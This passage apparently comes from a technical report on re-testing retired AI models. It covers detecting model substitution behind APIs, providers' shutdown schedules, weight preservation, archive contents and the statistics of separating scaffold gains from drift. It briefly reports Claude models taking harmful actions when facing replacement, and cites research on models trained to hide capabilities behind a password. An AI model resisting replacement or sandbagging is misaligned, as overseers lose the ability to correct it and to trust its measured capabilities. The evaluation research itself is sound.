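Without GPT-4's weights, outsiders can't use either of these tests to check gpt-4-0613. Fang and colleagues' method, KBF, instead uses stored answers to questions about obscure numerical facts at the edge of a model's knowledge, such as the boiling point of hexamethyldisilazane. A model may give the same answer to such a question every time, even if it's wrong, while other models give different answers.

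To build a fingerprint, the researchers have the original model propose facts, ask it about each one several times, and keep the questions with stable answers. They then ask all the questions once more to measure how often the same model changes its answers. GPT-5.4, for example, gave a different answer to about 5 of 317 questions. Because that count could be low by chance, the method uses an upper limit on the rate of changed answers, here about 4%. A suspect endpoint would then need roughly 20 mismatches in 317 to be flagged.

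KBF detected all 155 cases in which one of the 16 models replaced another from the same or a higher price class. It raised no false alarms in 16 repeat tests of the original models, or in 28 more in September 2026. A test of GPT-6 Astra, the most expensive model, cost about 67 cents. Fang and colleagues also checked 28 endpoints on six reseller platforms and flagged seven, six of which were advertised as serving Claude models. They don't know what caused the mismatches.

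If a provider replaced an archived model, it would probably use a newer and better one, so KBF's less favourable results matter more here. KBF missed 13 of 85 cases in which a more expensive model replaced a cheaper one, and GPT-4.1-nano was the original model in ten of them. A stronger model knows many of the facts that a weaker one only just knows, so it gives the same answers. All 13 misses involved fingerprints with at most 115 questions, so adding questions might help.

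Wang and colleagues built their test, AgentProv, on tool choices, as in the calendar example. It uses 20 prompts with 50 answers each, and the 1,000 requests cost less than a dollar. The test told apart all 630 pairs among 36 open models and raised no false alarms when comparing a model with itself. It also told nine OpenAI models apart. The test requires a model that can call tools, so it would probably suit gpt-4-0613 better than gpt-4-0314, which came out before OpenAI added function calling.

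The table compares the five tests. The third column gives the false alarms when only the settings or the system prompt differed. The figures come from different experiments, so small differences between them mean little.

| Test | What the evaluator must have | False alarms | A change it usually missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | Saved answers | 10 of 15 | 8-bit compression |
| Rank-based uniformity test | Weights | 8 of 15 | 8-bit compression |
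| API-TAIL | Weights | At most 6.9% per endpoint | Previous Qwen release, long answers |
| KBF | Saved answers | 0 of 30 | Stronger models in place of GPT-4.1-nano |
| AgentProv | Saved tool choices | 1 of 15 | GPT-5.4-mini answering 60% of requests for GPT-5.4 |

### What counts as the same model?

The studies disagree about Model Equality Testing. Fang and colleagues found that it raised false alarms in 29 of 30 trials with unchanged models. Mei and colleagues found that it almost never raised false alarms but could not detect a substitute that answered 10% of requests. Each team ran the rival tests itself, in conditions that its own method was designed for. But the results probably differ mainly because Mei and colleagues raised the test's threshold until every legitimate combination of settings passed, after which the substitutes passed too.

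This reflects a disagreement about what the test is for. A test used to accuse a reseller of fraud should not flag a different system prompt, because an honest reseller may add one. Wang and colleagues therefore count such a flag as an error. In their experiment, a system message containing only a space made Model Equality Testing flag three of five models.

A re-tester, unlike an auditor of resellers, needs to detect hidden prompts because they could distort a re-test. One line in Claude Code's system prompt lowered a score by 3%. AgentProv accepted four of five endpoints where the token count suggested hidden text, which is a good result for an audit of resellers but would falsely reassure a re-tester. A sensitive test is more useful for checking an archived model, provided the evaluator first measures ordinary variation by comparing answers from the same endpoint on different days.

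### The need for a saved reference

All these tests compare the suspect model with a trusted reference. For closed models, Wang and colleagues use the developer's official API, so they can't check whether the developer itself has changed the model. An evaluator in 2026 could show that a reseller's gpt-4-0613 matches OpenAI's, but not that OpenAI's matches the one it served in 2023. That would require answers saved in 2023, along with the exact prompts and settings.

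In the GPT-4 example, the first evaluator may have kept the transcripts of the 100 tasks, but they are a poor reference because there is only one per task. Swapping the old and new answers to a task does not change the distance between them, so shuffling answers within tasks cannot show whether that distance is larger than chance would produce. The evaluator needs a measure that can rise or fall from the old answer to the new one, such as length. If the new answers are shorter on 80 of the 100 tasks, chance is a very unlikely explanation. Comparing lengths would easily have caught the shortening of GPT-4's answers about prime numbers in 2023, but it would miss a change that did not affect length.

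Old collections of answers may also help. For example, a re-tester with access to the daily GPT-3.5 answers that Tu and colleagues collected in 2023 could ask the same questions again and compare the answers. For current models, an evaluator could avoid the problem by saving 50 answers to each of 20 prompts at the time of the first test, which would cost about as much as one AgentProv audit. Collecting them over several days would be safer, since an evaluator who saved answers only during the worst hour of August 2025 would have used a faulty model as the baseline.

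### From a detected change to a changed score

A detected change may have no effect on a benchmark. The missing space on Hugging Face's service made a Mistral model's answers look different in every trial, but it would hardly matter to a grader who reads the answers. There is no general way to convert the distance between two sets of answers into benchmark points. A model could start to favour a different calendar tool and still solve as many programming tasks as before.

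Only a baseline rerun measures the change in the score directly, but it is much less sensitive than comparing answers. With 100 tasks and a success rate of 20%, each score has a standard error of 4 points. The difference between two independent scores has a standard error of 4 × √2 ≈ 5.7 points, so the evaluator could miss a real drop of 10 points. Running the same tasks both times reduces the error somewhat. If the baseline score is steady but the answers have clearly changed, the serving stack or the model is different, but the effect on the score is probably not huge.

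### A passed test isn't proof of identity

A "same" result from KBF means only that it found too few mismatches to rule out noise. A small change in the model, a short list of questions or a substitute that answers only some requests can all produce this result. AgentProv no longer detected GPT-4o-mini served as GPT-4o when the real model answered half the requests. With two rounds of questions, KBF detected a substitute 95% of the time only if it answered at least a certain share of requests, which ranged from 15% to 55% depending on the models.

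By these figures, an outsider would probably not have noticed the misrouting of Sonnet 4 in August 2025, when it affected 0.8% of requests. Even in the worst hour, when it affected 16%, it would have been hard to detect, because the wrong servers were still running Sonnet 4 and their answers would have differed less than another model's.

A dishonest provider could also recognise the test questions and answer them with the real model. Wang and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to imitate a larger one's tool choices on 48 prompts. The small model passed on those prompts but failed on 12 new ones, which suggests that evaluators should keep some questions private. Developers have less reason than resellers to cheat this way, so for most re-tests of archived models the bigger worry is an unnoticed accidental fault.

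Such faults may be brief. Willison mentions an earlier one that affected Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 for 56.5 hours. A re-test during those hours could have produced a misleading score, even though identity checks a week before and a week after would have passed. Evaluators therefore need to mix the check questions among the benchmark tasks and send both through the same provider.

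## Which old models can still be run, and are saved weights enough?

Identity checks require a provider that still serves the old model. The July re-test in the GPT-4 example would have come three months before gpt-4-0613's shutdown date, and repeating it in December would have required OpenAI's help. Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of its released models but rarely lets outsiders run the retired ones. Even an evaluator who has the weights needs much more to repeat an old test.

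### How long providers serve a dated model

The table shows the ages at which some dated models left or will leave the standard API, and the notice customers got. Ages are counted from the date in the model's name. The dates come from OpenAI's lists of shutdowns and Anthropic's *Model deprecations*.

| Model | Shutdown date | Age in months | Notice in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4-32k-0314 | 6 June 2025 | 27 | 12 |
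| gpt-4-0314 | 26 March 2026 | 36 | 6 |
| gpt-4-0613 | 23 October 2026 | 40 | 6 |
| gpt-5-2025-08-07 | 11 December 2026 | 16 | 6 |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 14 January 2027 | 21 | 3 |
| claude-3-opus-20240229 | 5 January 2026 | 22 | 6 |
| claude-3-7-sonnet-20250219 | 19 February 2026 | 12 | 4 |
| claude-opus-4-20250514 | 15 June 2026 | 13 | 2 |
| claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929 | 30 November 2026 | 14 | 2 |

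Closed models now become unavailable much sooner after release than GPT-4 did. In early December 2026, the oldest Claude model available to every API customer was Haiku 4.5, from October 2025. After OpenAI withdraws GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 in January, its oldest general text model will apparently be GPT-5.1, from November 2025, which it plans to shut down on 1 April. An evaluator who waits two or three years to re-test a closed model will usually find that it is no longer available.

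Announced shutdown dates can change. In June 2023, OpenAI told developers that gpt-4-0314 would work until 13 June 2024, but then kept it running for another 21 months. OpenAI's records also list two shutdown dates for gpt-4-1106-preview, 26 March and 23 October 2026. OpenAI's November 2026 list of upcoming shutdowns no longer includes gpt-4-0613, which suggests that OpenAI shut the model down on schedule.

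OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models, three months for specialised variants, and possibly as little as two weeks for previews. It reserves the right to retire models sooner for safety or legal reasons. On 14 October 2026, it gave three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and a user on OpenAI's developer forum objected that this was less than the required notice. Anthropic promises 60 days. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Model Deprecations* included a qualified promise of six months, but every notice since December 2025 has been between 60 and 62 days. That leaves little time to adapt a scaffold to an old model, run it and check the results.

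A model may last longer on another platform. Amazon Bedrock sets its own retirement dates, as does Google for the version of Claude it manages on its cloud. A company may also retire a model from its app and its API at different times. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 but left the API unchanged at the time (OpenAI, 2026).

Other platforms may still display a model's name after the model has been retired. *OpenAI model deprecations on March 26, 2026*, a notice from the automation service Make, told customers that existing workflows might still show a retired model's name, such as gpt-4-0314, while GPT-4.1 handled the requests. An evaluator who relied on the displayed name would have tested the wrong model.

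A provider can end fine-tuning of a model before it ends access to the model. In May 2026, OpenAI closed its self-service fine-tuning to organisations that had never used it, and from 6 January 2027 nobody will be able to start a new job on the service. Evaluators will still be able to prompt the remaining models, but they will no longer be able to use this service to fine-tune them for elicitation. OpenAI shuts down customers' existing fine-tuned models when it shuts down the base models.

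### What retirement has cost researchers

On 20 March 2023, OpenAI announced that it would shut down Codex on 23 March. Codex was a family of code-writing models that predated today's coding agent of the same name. Researchers complained that they would be unable to reproduce published experiments. OpenAI's records also list one of the models, code-davinci-002, as shut down on 4 January 2024, so some users may have kept access for longer. Anyone without access who doubted a Codex result could only examine whatever outputs the original researchers had saved.

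METR had more warning for two of the models in its Time Horizon 1.1 update. OpenAI gave a year's notice that it would shut down gpt-4-32k-0314 and three months' notice for o1-preview, an early reasoning model. METR ran both on its new tasks before they were shut down, but with Vivaria, its old evaluation software. By the time METR published the results in January 2026, neither model was in OpenAI's standard API, so METR could not simply rerun them with its new software. GPT-4o's results suggest that the software mattered little on those tasks, but this may not hold for the two retired models.

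Saved results sometimes make it unnecessary to rerun an old model. In March 2026, METR corrected an error in its statistical analysis, which should not have required new runs. METR also publishes the data behind both versions of its estimates, so outsiders can try other analyses. Someone who later finds a fault in a grader can also regrade old answers without rerunning the model, if the evaluators kept the answers and not just the scores.

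Stanford's HELM, a public collection of model evaluations, has this kind of record for gpt-3.5-turbo-0613 on a set of safety questions. The files include the test settings, the requests, the model's replies and a score for each item. They date from 10 and 11 September 2024, and OpenAI shut the model down on 13 September. Researchers can still apply a new grader to those replies, but they can't see how the model would have responded to a better prompt. In October 2026, a user on OpenAI's forum was looking for archived outputs and benchmark data from the same model.

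### Anthropic's pledge to keep weights

Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (4 November 2025) commits the company to keeping the weights of all its publicly released models, and of models "deployed for significant internal use moving forward", for at least as long as it exists. Anthropic wants to be able to make past models available again, and it lists the loss of research on them as a downside of retiring them. Its other reasons are users' attachment to particular models, the models' possible welfare, and tests in which some Claude models took harmful actions when they faced replacement.

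Anthropic's core promise still had the same wording in October 2026. The Decoder reports that Anthropic repeated the promise in Claude's constitution, which describes how the company wants its models to behave.

Keeping a model's weights doesn't give outsiders access to them. Anthropic calls preservation a low-cost step, but the cost of serving models grows roughly in proportion to their number. For example, a model with a trillion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, would take up 2 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. To serve it at that precision, a company would need at least 25 graphics processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and would have to keep them ready even if hardly anyone used the model.

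Anthropic later made an exception for Claude 3 Opus, which it retired on 5 January 2026. According to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the model remained available to paying users of Anthropic's claude.ai app and, by request, through the API. Anthropic intends to grant API requests liberally. The API is more useful than the app for re-tests because it gives the evaluator more control over the prompt and tools. Anthropic made no similar commitment for other models. In its current policy, it acknowledges that researchers lose access when a model retires, and says only that it hopes to reopen past models "at some point".

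OpenAI and Google don't appear to have made a comparable public pledge. In November 2025, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that Anthropic's steps went beyond anything he had seen at other AI companies, though this was a commentator's impression and not a systematic search. OpenAI's deprecation policy doesn't mention keeping weights, but it says some developers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after a shutdown, which would require OpenAI to still have the weights. A company that has made no pledge may therefore still keep its old models, but outsiders can't be sure that it does.

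Dependence on the developer is a particular problem for audits. Suppose an outside evaluator suspects that a developer underestimated a model's dangerous capabilities before release. If the model has since been retired, the evaluator needs the developer's permission to check, and the result may embarrass the developer. Developers also have a legitimate reason to limit access, because each additional copy of the weights increases the risk of theft. The evaluator could ask the developer to run the test, but would then have to trust the developer to use the right model and report every result.

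### What an archive must contain

Suppose OpenAI did give the second evaluator the weights of gpt-4-0613. The evaluator would have the one component that nobody can reconstruct from saved transcripts or documentation. But the 2023 score also depended on the software that used the weights and on the test around them. A full archive needs at least the following:

| Item | Why a re-tester needs it |
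|---|---|
| Weights and a checksum | To run the model and confirm that the file is unchanged |
| Tokenizer and chat format | To turn text into the input the model learned to read |
| Inference code and numerical precision | To compute the next word in the same way |
| System prompt and sampling settings | To give the same hidden instructions and degree of randomness |
| Scaffold and tool interfaces | To let the model act as it could in the first test |
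| Task environments, graders and helper models | To set the same problems and score them by the same rules |
| Original transcripts | To check that the rebuilt system behaves like the old one |

The tokenizer splits text into tokens and assigns a number to each. If a model learned that token 500 means "cat" but is run with a tokenizer that uses 500 for "the", it receives a different sentence from the one the evaluator typed. The chat format marks where each speaker's turn begins and ends. An error in the chat format is harder to notice, because the model may still answer sensibly while following instructions less well.

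Numerical precision matters because computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Rounded to three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 is 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two fours first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. Different chips and software add numbers in different orders. This usually has no visible effect, but when two candidate words are almost equally probable, it can change which one the model picks, and with it the rest of the answer.

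Even rare differences add up over a long task. If rounding changes one word choice in 10,000 and an agent writes 20,000 tokens, the chance of at least one change is

1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 86%.

These figures are hypothetical, but they show why an archive shouldn't have to reproduce every transcript word for word. A more realistic goal is a success rate that matches the original within the usual random variation. Software bugs can distort results more than rounding does, as the faults in Claude in 2025 showed, so the archive should contain the exact version of the inference code, along with the compiler and other programs it depends on.

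A newer API may not let re-testers restore the original sampling settings. Anthropic removed temperature and two related settings from the API version dated 21 October 2026, so a re-tester who needs a temperature of 0.1 has to use an earlier API version and a model that still accepts that setting. OpenAI doesn't allow custom temperatures for GPT-6 Astra. It also doesn't reveal the probabilities that Astra assigns to words, so evaluators can't save them to check later that they're testing the same model.

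Tool interfaces can disappear while the model remains. On 26 August 2026, OpenAI shut down its Assistants API, which some developers used to build agents. A scaffold written for it no longer runs without changes, even with a model that OpenAI still serves. OpenAI also scheduled its Evals platform and customers' stored prompts to end on 30 November 2026. An evaluator who kept a test only there needed to copy it before that date.

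Provider-run scaffolds carry a similar risk. OpenAI runs the control code for its Agents API, which has been in public beta since September 2026. On 30 October, it changed the default for compaction, the step that shortens an agent's record of earlier work, to run in the background. Customers can reverse this change with a setting, but they can't archive the control code. Evaluators who run an open scaffold on their own machines can save all of it.

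Evaluators also need to preserve the task environment. A programming task from 2023 may download software packages during the test, and three years later it may get newer versions or none at all. Evaluators can store the whole environment as a container, which bundles the operating system files and programs a task needs. Tasks that use live websites are harder to preserve, because a saved copy of a site usually supports only the actions that someone recorded.

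Retiring a model can also make tests of other models unrepeatable. If an evaluator in 2023 used gpt-4-0314 to simulate the customer or grade the answers, nobody can repeat that test through the standard API today, even if the model under test has open weights. An evaluator can avoid this problem by using an open-weight model as the grader or simulated customer and archiving it with the other test materials.

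An archive should sometimes include a known fault. After OpenAI fixed the image-encoding bug in GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, ordinary customers had no more use for the faulty encoder. But researchers still need it to reproduce scores from before 25 September, and they need the repaired version to test how well the models understand images. If the archive keeps both, researchers can measure how much the bug lowered the scores.

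A checksum is a short code computed from a file. With a secure method such as SHA-256, changing a single bit of the weights almost certainly changes the code, so two people with matching codes can be confident that they have the same file. Different codes don't prove that the models differ, because saving the same weights in another file format also changes the code. A checksum identifies only the file, so it won't reveal a wrong tokenizer, a hidden prompt or a server running something else.

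### Open and closed weights

With an open-weight model, outsiders can build this archive themselves. They can download the weights on the day of the first test, record the checksum, and store the inference code and task environments with them. Years later, they can run their copy without anyone's permission, even if the original download has disappeared, and they can try any sampling settings and fine-tune it. They still need suitable hardware and a licence that allows the work.

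Open weights don't guarantee that an old result is reproducible. If the first evaluator used a commercial service, the provider may have compressed the model or changed its settings. The re-tester would then need that provider's settings as well as the public weights. Old models can also be awkward to use in new tests, which is one reason METR didn't re-run GPT-2 even though its weights are public.

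Developers could make closed models easier to re-test by releasing their weights at retirement. A user on OpenAI's forum asked the company to do this for its video model Sora 2 before the shutdown on 24 September 2026. But a developer can't take a release back, so if better scaffolds later make the model more dangerous than it seemed, anyone with a copy can run it with those scaffolds.

A less risky step would be to publish only a checksum of the weights when a model is released. This reveals nothing useful about the weights, but an auditor who later gets access to the stored file could confirm that it hasn't changed. The checksum wouldn't prove that the API had served that file. Evaluators can save their own prompts, scaffold, tasks and transcripts without the developer's help. They may depend on the developer for the tokenizer, the serving code and any hidden system prompt, none of which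 Anthropic's preservation pledge mentions.

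## How can a re-test separate a real gain from the three confounds?

Few evaluators who re-test an old model will have a complete archive of the first test. They can still roughly estimate how much of a higher score comes from a real gain and how much from the confounds by running the old scaffold on today's model and both scaffolds on new tasks. One step of this estimate depends on an assumption that nobody can check without the original model.

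### An invented example

The figures in this example are invented. In 2023, an evaluator gave a closed model 200 programming tasks, and it solved 30% of them. In 2026, a second evaluator requests the model under the same name, gives it the same tasks in a new scaffold and gets 48%. The re-elicitation gain is 18 points. The second evaluator then does a baseline rerun, with the old scaffold and settings, and gets 36%.

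| | Old scaffold | New scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, 2023 | 30% | unknown |
| Present model, 2026 | 36% | 48% |

In the old scaffold, today's model scores 6 points more than the original did. That is the drift, as seen through the old scaffold. In the bottom row only the scaffold differs, so the new scaffold adds 12 points to today's model:

18 = (36 − 30) + (48 − 36) = 6 + 12.

Without the baseline rerun, the evaluator would have credited the new scaffold with all 18 points.

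Changes outside the model may have contributed to the 6 points. For example, newer software packages may have made some tasks easier. To check for this, the evaluator can run an open-weight model on their own machines as a control. If the first evaluator also tested that model in 2023, and the same weights now score 6 points higher in the old scaffold, the cause is probably the tasks or the grader, not the API.

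Next, the second evaluator writes 200 new tasks of the same kind and difficulty and doesn't show them to the scaffold's developers. On these held-out tasks, today's model scores 36% with the old scaffold and 43% with the new one. So 7 of the 12 points carry over to new tasks, and 5 are specific to the old ones.

The old scaffold scored 36% on both sets, so they are probably about equally hard. Today's model is also less likely to have memorised many of the old tasks, because memorised answers would help in the old scaffold too. The 5 points therefore probably come from the new scaffold, either because its developers tuned it on the old tasks or because it gives the model access to leaked answers.

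To tell tuning from leaked answers, the evaluator can block one possible source of leaks at a time. Suppose the new scaffold gains 5 points more on the old tasks than on the new ones, and switching off web search lowers its score by 5 points on the old tasks and 2 on the new ones. The new tasks had no leaked answers, so those 2 points reflect the ordinary usefulness of search. The other 3 points lost on the old tasks probably came from leaked answers. That leaves 2 points of the original 5-point gap, which could come from tuning or from a leak through another source.

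A gap between old and new tasks can also arise without overfitting or leaks. METR compared models' time horizons on its whole task suite with their horizons on the roughly 85% of tasks that it keeps private. For most models, the two 50% horizons differed by 5–10% or less, but that of Claude Opus 4.6 was 40% lower on the private tasks, at 7 hours 11 minutes instead of 11 hours 59 minutes. The difference was almost entirely due to a few public tasks from RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems about optimising something. Leaked solutions could explain this, but Opus 4.6 seems to be good at such tasks in general, and Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. METR suspects that the result just shows how far a few tasks can move a time horizon. In the invented example, the 5 points could likewise mean that the new tasks include fewer problems that suit the new scaffold.

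The opposite mistake is to use new tasks that are too similar to the old ones. When METR checks how well its statistical models predict unseen results, it leaves out whole families of tasks, because tasks within a family can be nearly alike. A re-tester should likewise choose new tasks from families that weren't used to tune the scaffold. If a "new" task is the old server repair with a different server name, a scaffold tuned on the old task will do well on it, and the evaluator will mistake overfitting for a gain that carries over to new tasks.

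### The missing cell

The empty cell in the table is the score the original model would have got with the new scaffold. That score matters most for judging the first evaluation, which tested the original model.

If drift adds the same 6 points with either scaffold, the original model's missing score with the new scaffold is 48 − 6 = 42%, and the new scaffold would have added 12 points to that model as well. The scaffold's 7-point gain on new tasks would also apply to the original model if drift did not change the scaffold's effect on those tasks.

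But the provider may have since fine-tuned the model to use tools. The original model might have gotten many of the new scaffold's tool calls wrong and scored only 33%. The scaffold would then have added 3 points to the original model, and the other 9 would appear only when both the model and the scaffold changed. No analysis of the three known scores can tell these two cases apart.

Adding the gain measured on one model version to another version's score can give a badly wrong estimate. The step-by-step instruction helped GPT-4's March 2023 version far more than its June 2023 version. On happy numbers, adding the June gain to the March version's plain-prompt score would have predicted 30.2% with the instruction, but the March version actually scored 83.6%.

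Starace tested the same assumption on five recent models by fitting two regressions to the GAIA results. In one, the effects of model and scaffold add up, and in the other, a scaffold's effect can differ from model to model. These differences between models were statistically significant however he treated the failed runs. Two versions of one model are usually more alike than models from different companies, but the GPT-4 result shows that this isn't guaranteed.

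The word "add" is also ambiguous. Starace's regressions add effects on the logarithm of the odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure), which would make the missing score in the example about 41% instead of 42%. The two methods would differ more for scores near 0% or 100%.

An evaluator who can't run the original model can test both scaffolds on related snapshots that are still available. If the new scaffold adds between 10 and 13 points to each of four snapshots from the same family, 12 points is a reasonable guess for the original. If the changes range from −5 to 25 points, the evaluator should leave the cell empty.

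### How precise are the parts?

With 200 tasks and one attempt at each, chance can easily shift a score by several points. If we treat the two runs on the new tasks as independent, the standard error of the 7-point difference is

√(0.36 × 0.64 / 200 + 0.43 × 0.57 / 200) ≈ 0.049,

or 4.9 points. The table gives the same calculation for every part of the gain.

| Part of the gain | Points | Standard error | 95% interval |
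|---|---|---|---|
| Whole gain | 18 | 4.8 | 9 to 27 |
| Drift, seen through the old scaffold | 6 | 4.7 | −3 to 15 |
| New scaffold, old tasks | 12 | 4.9 | 2 to 22 |
| New scaffold, new tasks | 7 | 4.9 | −3 to 17 |
| Specific to the old tasks | 5 | 6.9 | −9 to 19 |

The total gain is clearly more than chance, but how it divides between the causes is very uncertain. The data are compatible with zero drift, zero gain on new tasks, or zero effect from overfitting and leakage. The last row is the least precise because it combines four scores.

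The evaluator can do better without any new runs by comparing the scaffolds task by task, as Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends. Suppose the new scaffold solves 30 of the new tasks that the old one failed and fails 16 that the old one solved. The net gain is 14 tasks, or 7 points. On the other 154 tasks the scaffolds had the same result, so the difficulty of those tasks no longer adds noise. The standard error becomes

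√((46/200 − 0.07²) / 200) ≈ 0.034.

The interval around the 7 points now runs from about 0.4 to 13.6, which just excludes zero.

This improvement is typical. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, analysed more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, as a rule of thumb for many benchmarks, the difference in a paired comparison has about the same standard error as a single score. For a score of 36% on 200 tasks, both standard errors would be 3.4 points.

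Repeated runs reduce what Wang calls prediction noise, the variation between attempts at the same task, but not data noise, the variation that comes from which tasks happen to be in the test. On MATH500, a set of 500 math problems, Wang's figures imply that prediction noise typically made up more than four fifths of the variance in a paired comparison. If the share were four fifths in our example, running each scaffold four times on every task would reduce the standard error from 3.4 to about 2.1 points and narrow the interval to roughly 3 to 11 points.

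Pairing and repetition work best together. For HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang calculates that two models scoring around 50% must differ by 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant in an unpaired comparison of single runs. Either pairing the results or averaging repeated runs lowers this threshold to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

The 5 points specific to the old tasks remain uncertain. Even with four paired runs on both sets of tasks, their standard error would be about 3 points, and unlimited repeats would reduce it only to about 2. The remaining noise comes from having two different sets of tasks, so the evaluator would need more tasks to reduce it further. The estimate of drift is also limited because nobody can repeat the 2023 run. If the first evaluator kept the result for each task, the second can at least pair those results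 with the baseline rerun.

A test is less precise when some of its tasks are related. If ten tasks come from one software project, a scaffold that can't install that project may fail all ten. Miller gives formulas that correct for such groups. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, correcting for them tripled the standard error. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that mixed-effects models, the type of regression Starace used, often estimate the uncertainty of benchmark scores more precisely than current techniques do.

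Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to reduce noise, because this changes the model's behaviour and can even make the scores vary more from question to question. In a re-test, it would also add another difference from the original run.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* uses two methods that can improve a baseline rerun. The first is a null test, in which the evaluator compares two samples from the same model to see how large a difference appears when nothing has changed. The second is a limit, fixed in advance, below which a difference counts as unimportant. If the limit were 3 points, the interval in our example, −3 to 15, would neither show nor rule out important drift, so reporting only "no significant drift" would be falsely reassuring.

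### What an evaluator can conclude with different access

With the original weights, the evaluator can fill in the missing cell. The evaluator first repeats the old test and checks that the score is close to 30%. If it is far off, the rebuilt serving stack, the task environment or the grader probably differs from the 2023 version, and the evaluator should find the cause before going on. Suppose the old test gives 31%, and on the new tasks the original model scores 31% with the old scaffold and 37% with the new one. The evaluator can then conclude, without assuming anything about drift, that the new scaffold adds about 6 points to the original model. Saved weights don't protect against answers that leak during the test, though.

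If the provider still serves the dated snapshot, the weights are probably the same, but the serving stack may not be. The evaluator needs several baseline reruns and, if the first evaluator saved enough answers, an identity test. If neither shows an important change, the evaluator can reasonably credit the original model with the 7 points that carried over, within their margin of error. If the answers have clearly changed, the 7 points apply only to the snapshot as the provider serves it in 2026, and the missing cell stays empty.

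An alias supports much weaker conclusions, because after three years it probably refers to a different model. The 6 points in our example might then be the difference between two model generations. The 12 and 7 points would still show what the new scaffold adds to the current model, but not what the first evaluation missed. If release notes show that the provider hasn't moved the alias since 2023, the evaluator can treat it like a snapshot.

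Someone who has only the transcripts can't try a new scaffold, but can still correct the old score. According to NIST, SWE-bench's maintainers had published logs of the submissions, so others could estimate how much the version-history loophole had affected the leaderboard. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has built a tool to search its own past transcripts for cheating.

Transcripts can also reveal that an old score was too low. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, which describes work at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), notes that a pass rate alone doesn't show whether someone could engineer the model to solve more tasks. In our example, the original model failed 140 of the 200 tasks. Suppose the transcripts show that a bug cut off the instructions in 20 of those runs. With the full instructions, the model could have solved anywhere from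 none to all of those 20 tasks, so its corrected score is between 30% and 40%. The transcripts can't narrow that range because they don't show what the model would have done without the bug.

### Why a failed re-test proves less than a successful one

Suppose the first evaluator concluded that no available scaffold could get the model to repair a certain kind of server fault. The second evaluator then gets the original model to repair it in nine out of ten fresh runs, with no leaked answers and with the model doing the difficult part. If the scaffold uses only methods that were available in 2023, the first conclusion was wrong, because one working scaffold is enough to refute it. If the model fails again, the second evaluator has ruled out only one more of the many possible scaffolds.

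An average can hide this kind of evidence. The 7-point gain on new tasks was barely distinguishable from chance, but there may be individual tasks that the old scaffold never solves in 20 attempts and the new one solves in 18 of 20. Anyone who searches 200 tasks for the most striking cases will find some by luck, so these need fresh runs too. The successes must also come from the original model, because if only an alias is left, it may point to a newer version that gained the ability later.

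*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that security measures must guard at least against the capabilities evaluators have demonstrated, but that no one can be certain how much further a model's real capabilities go. It also argues that, to assess the misuse of an existing model, evaluators would have to be better than potential attackers at finding ways to exploit it. A failed re-test by a small team with a few weeks' access is therefore weak evidence that attackers would fail too.

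Enough failures can still support a narrow claim. *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi) treats a claim of absence as a statistical test of whether the success rate is below a chosen threshold. Suppose the threshold is 1% and the model fails all 299 independent attempts. A model with a 1% success rate would fail every attempt with probability 0.99²⁹⁹, or about 5%. The evaluator can therefore say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below 1% with this scaffold on this kind of task. Another 299 failures would lower the bound to about 0.5%, but the bound would not apply to a different scaffold.

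A failure to elicit a capability is stronger evidence that the model lacks it if the evaluator's method has worked on a known case. *The Elicitation Game* used language models trained to hide a capability unless the prompt contained a password, and tested how well various elicitation techniques could bring it out. METR suggests running a whole evaluation on such a model to check that it detects the hidden ability. A re-tester could do the same with the new scaffold. If the scaffold can't bring out an ability the model is known to have, its failure on the archived model is weak evidence. Success on the test model is only partial reassurance, because a deliberately hidden skill may be easier to recover than one that nobody has found a way to use.

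### What published protocols cover

Several organisations have published advice on elicitation experiments. They had new models in mind, but much of the advice applies to re-tests.

UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* summarises a checklist that its researchers use. They set a suitable baseline, choose the type of analysis, run a pilot study, allow for differences between the tuning and test tasks, avoid data leakage, and report negative as well as positive results. Negative results matter in a re-test because they show how many scaffolds the team tried before finding the best one. The summary doesn't mention that a model may change behind its API.

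The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) comes closest to covering all three confounds. The Network brings together nine countries and the European Union. Its guidance is mainly for question-and-answer tests, although it says that many of its practices also suit agents. It recommends dividing the test items into three separate sets:

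- an exploratory set of two to five items for trying things out by hand
- a tuning set, typically 70–80% of the items, for adjusting prompts and settings
- an evaluation set, typically 20–30%, for the final result only

The Network describes tuning on the items used for the final score as one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. But its split suits large benchmarks better than small ones. An evaluator who divided 200 tasks this way would have about 50 left for the final comparison. In our example, the standard error of the 7-point difference would double to nearly 10 points in an unpaired comparison. The Network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute number of items usually matters more.

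The Network tells evaluators to guard against drift by recording the model version, the provider and all relevant settings. It also warns that a provider may serve a degraded model, and advises checking results on the exploratory set against published scores. With five items and a success rate of 36%, the standard error is 21 percentage points, so this check would catch a model that had stopped working but would almost certainly miss a change of 6 points.

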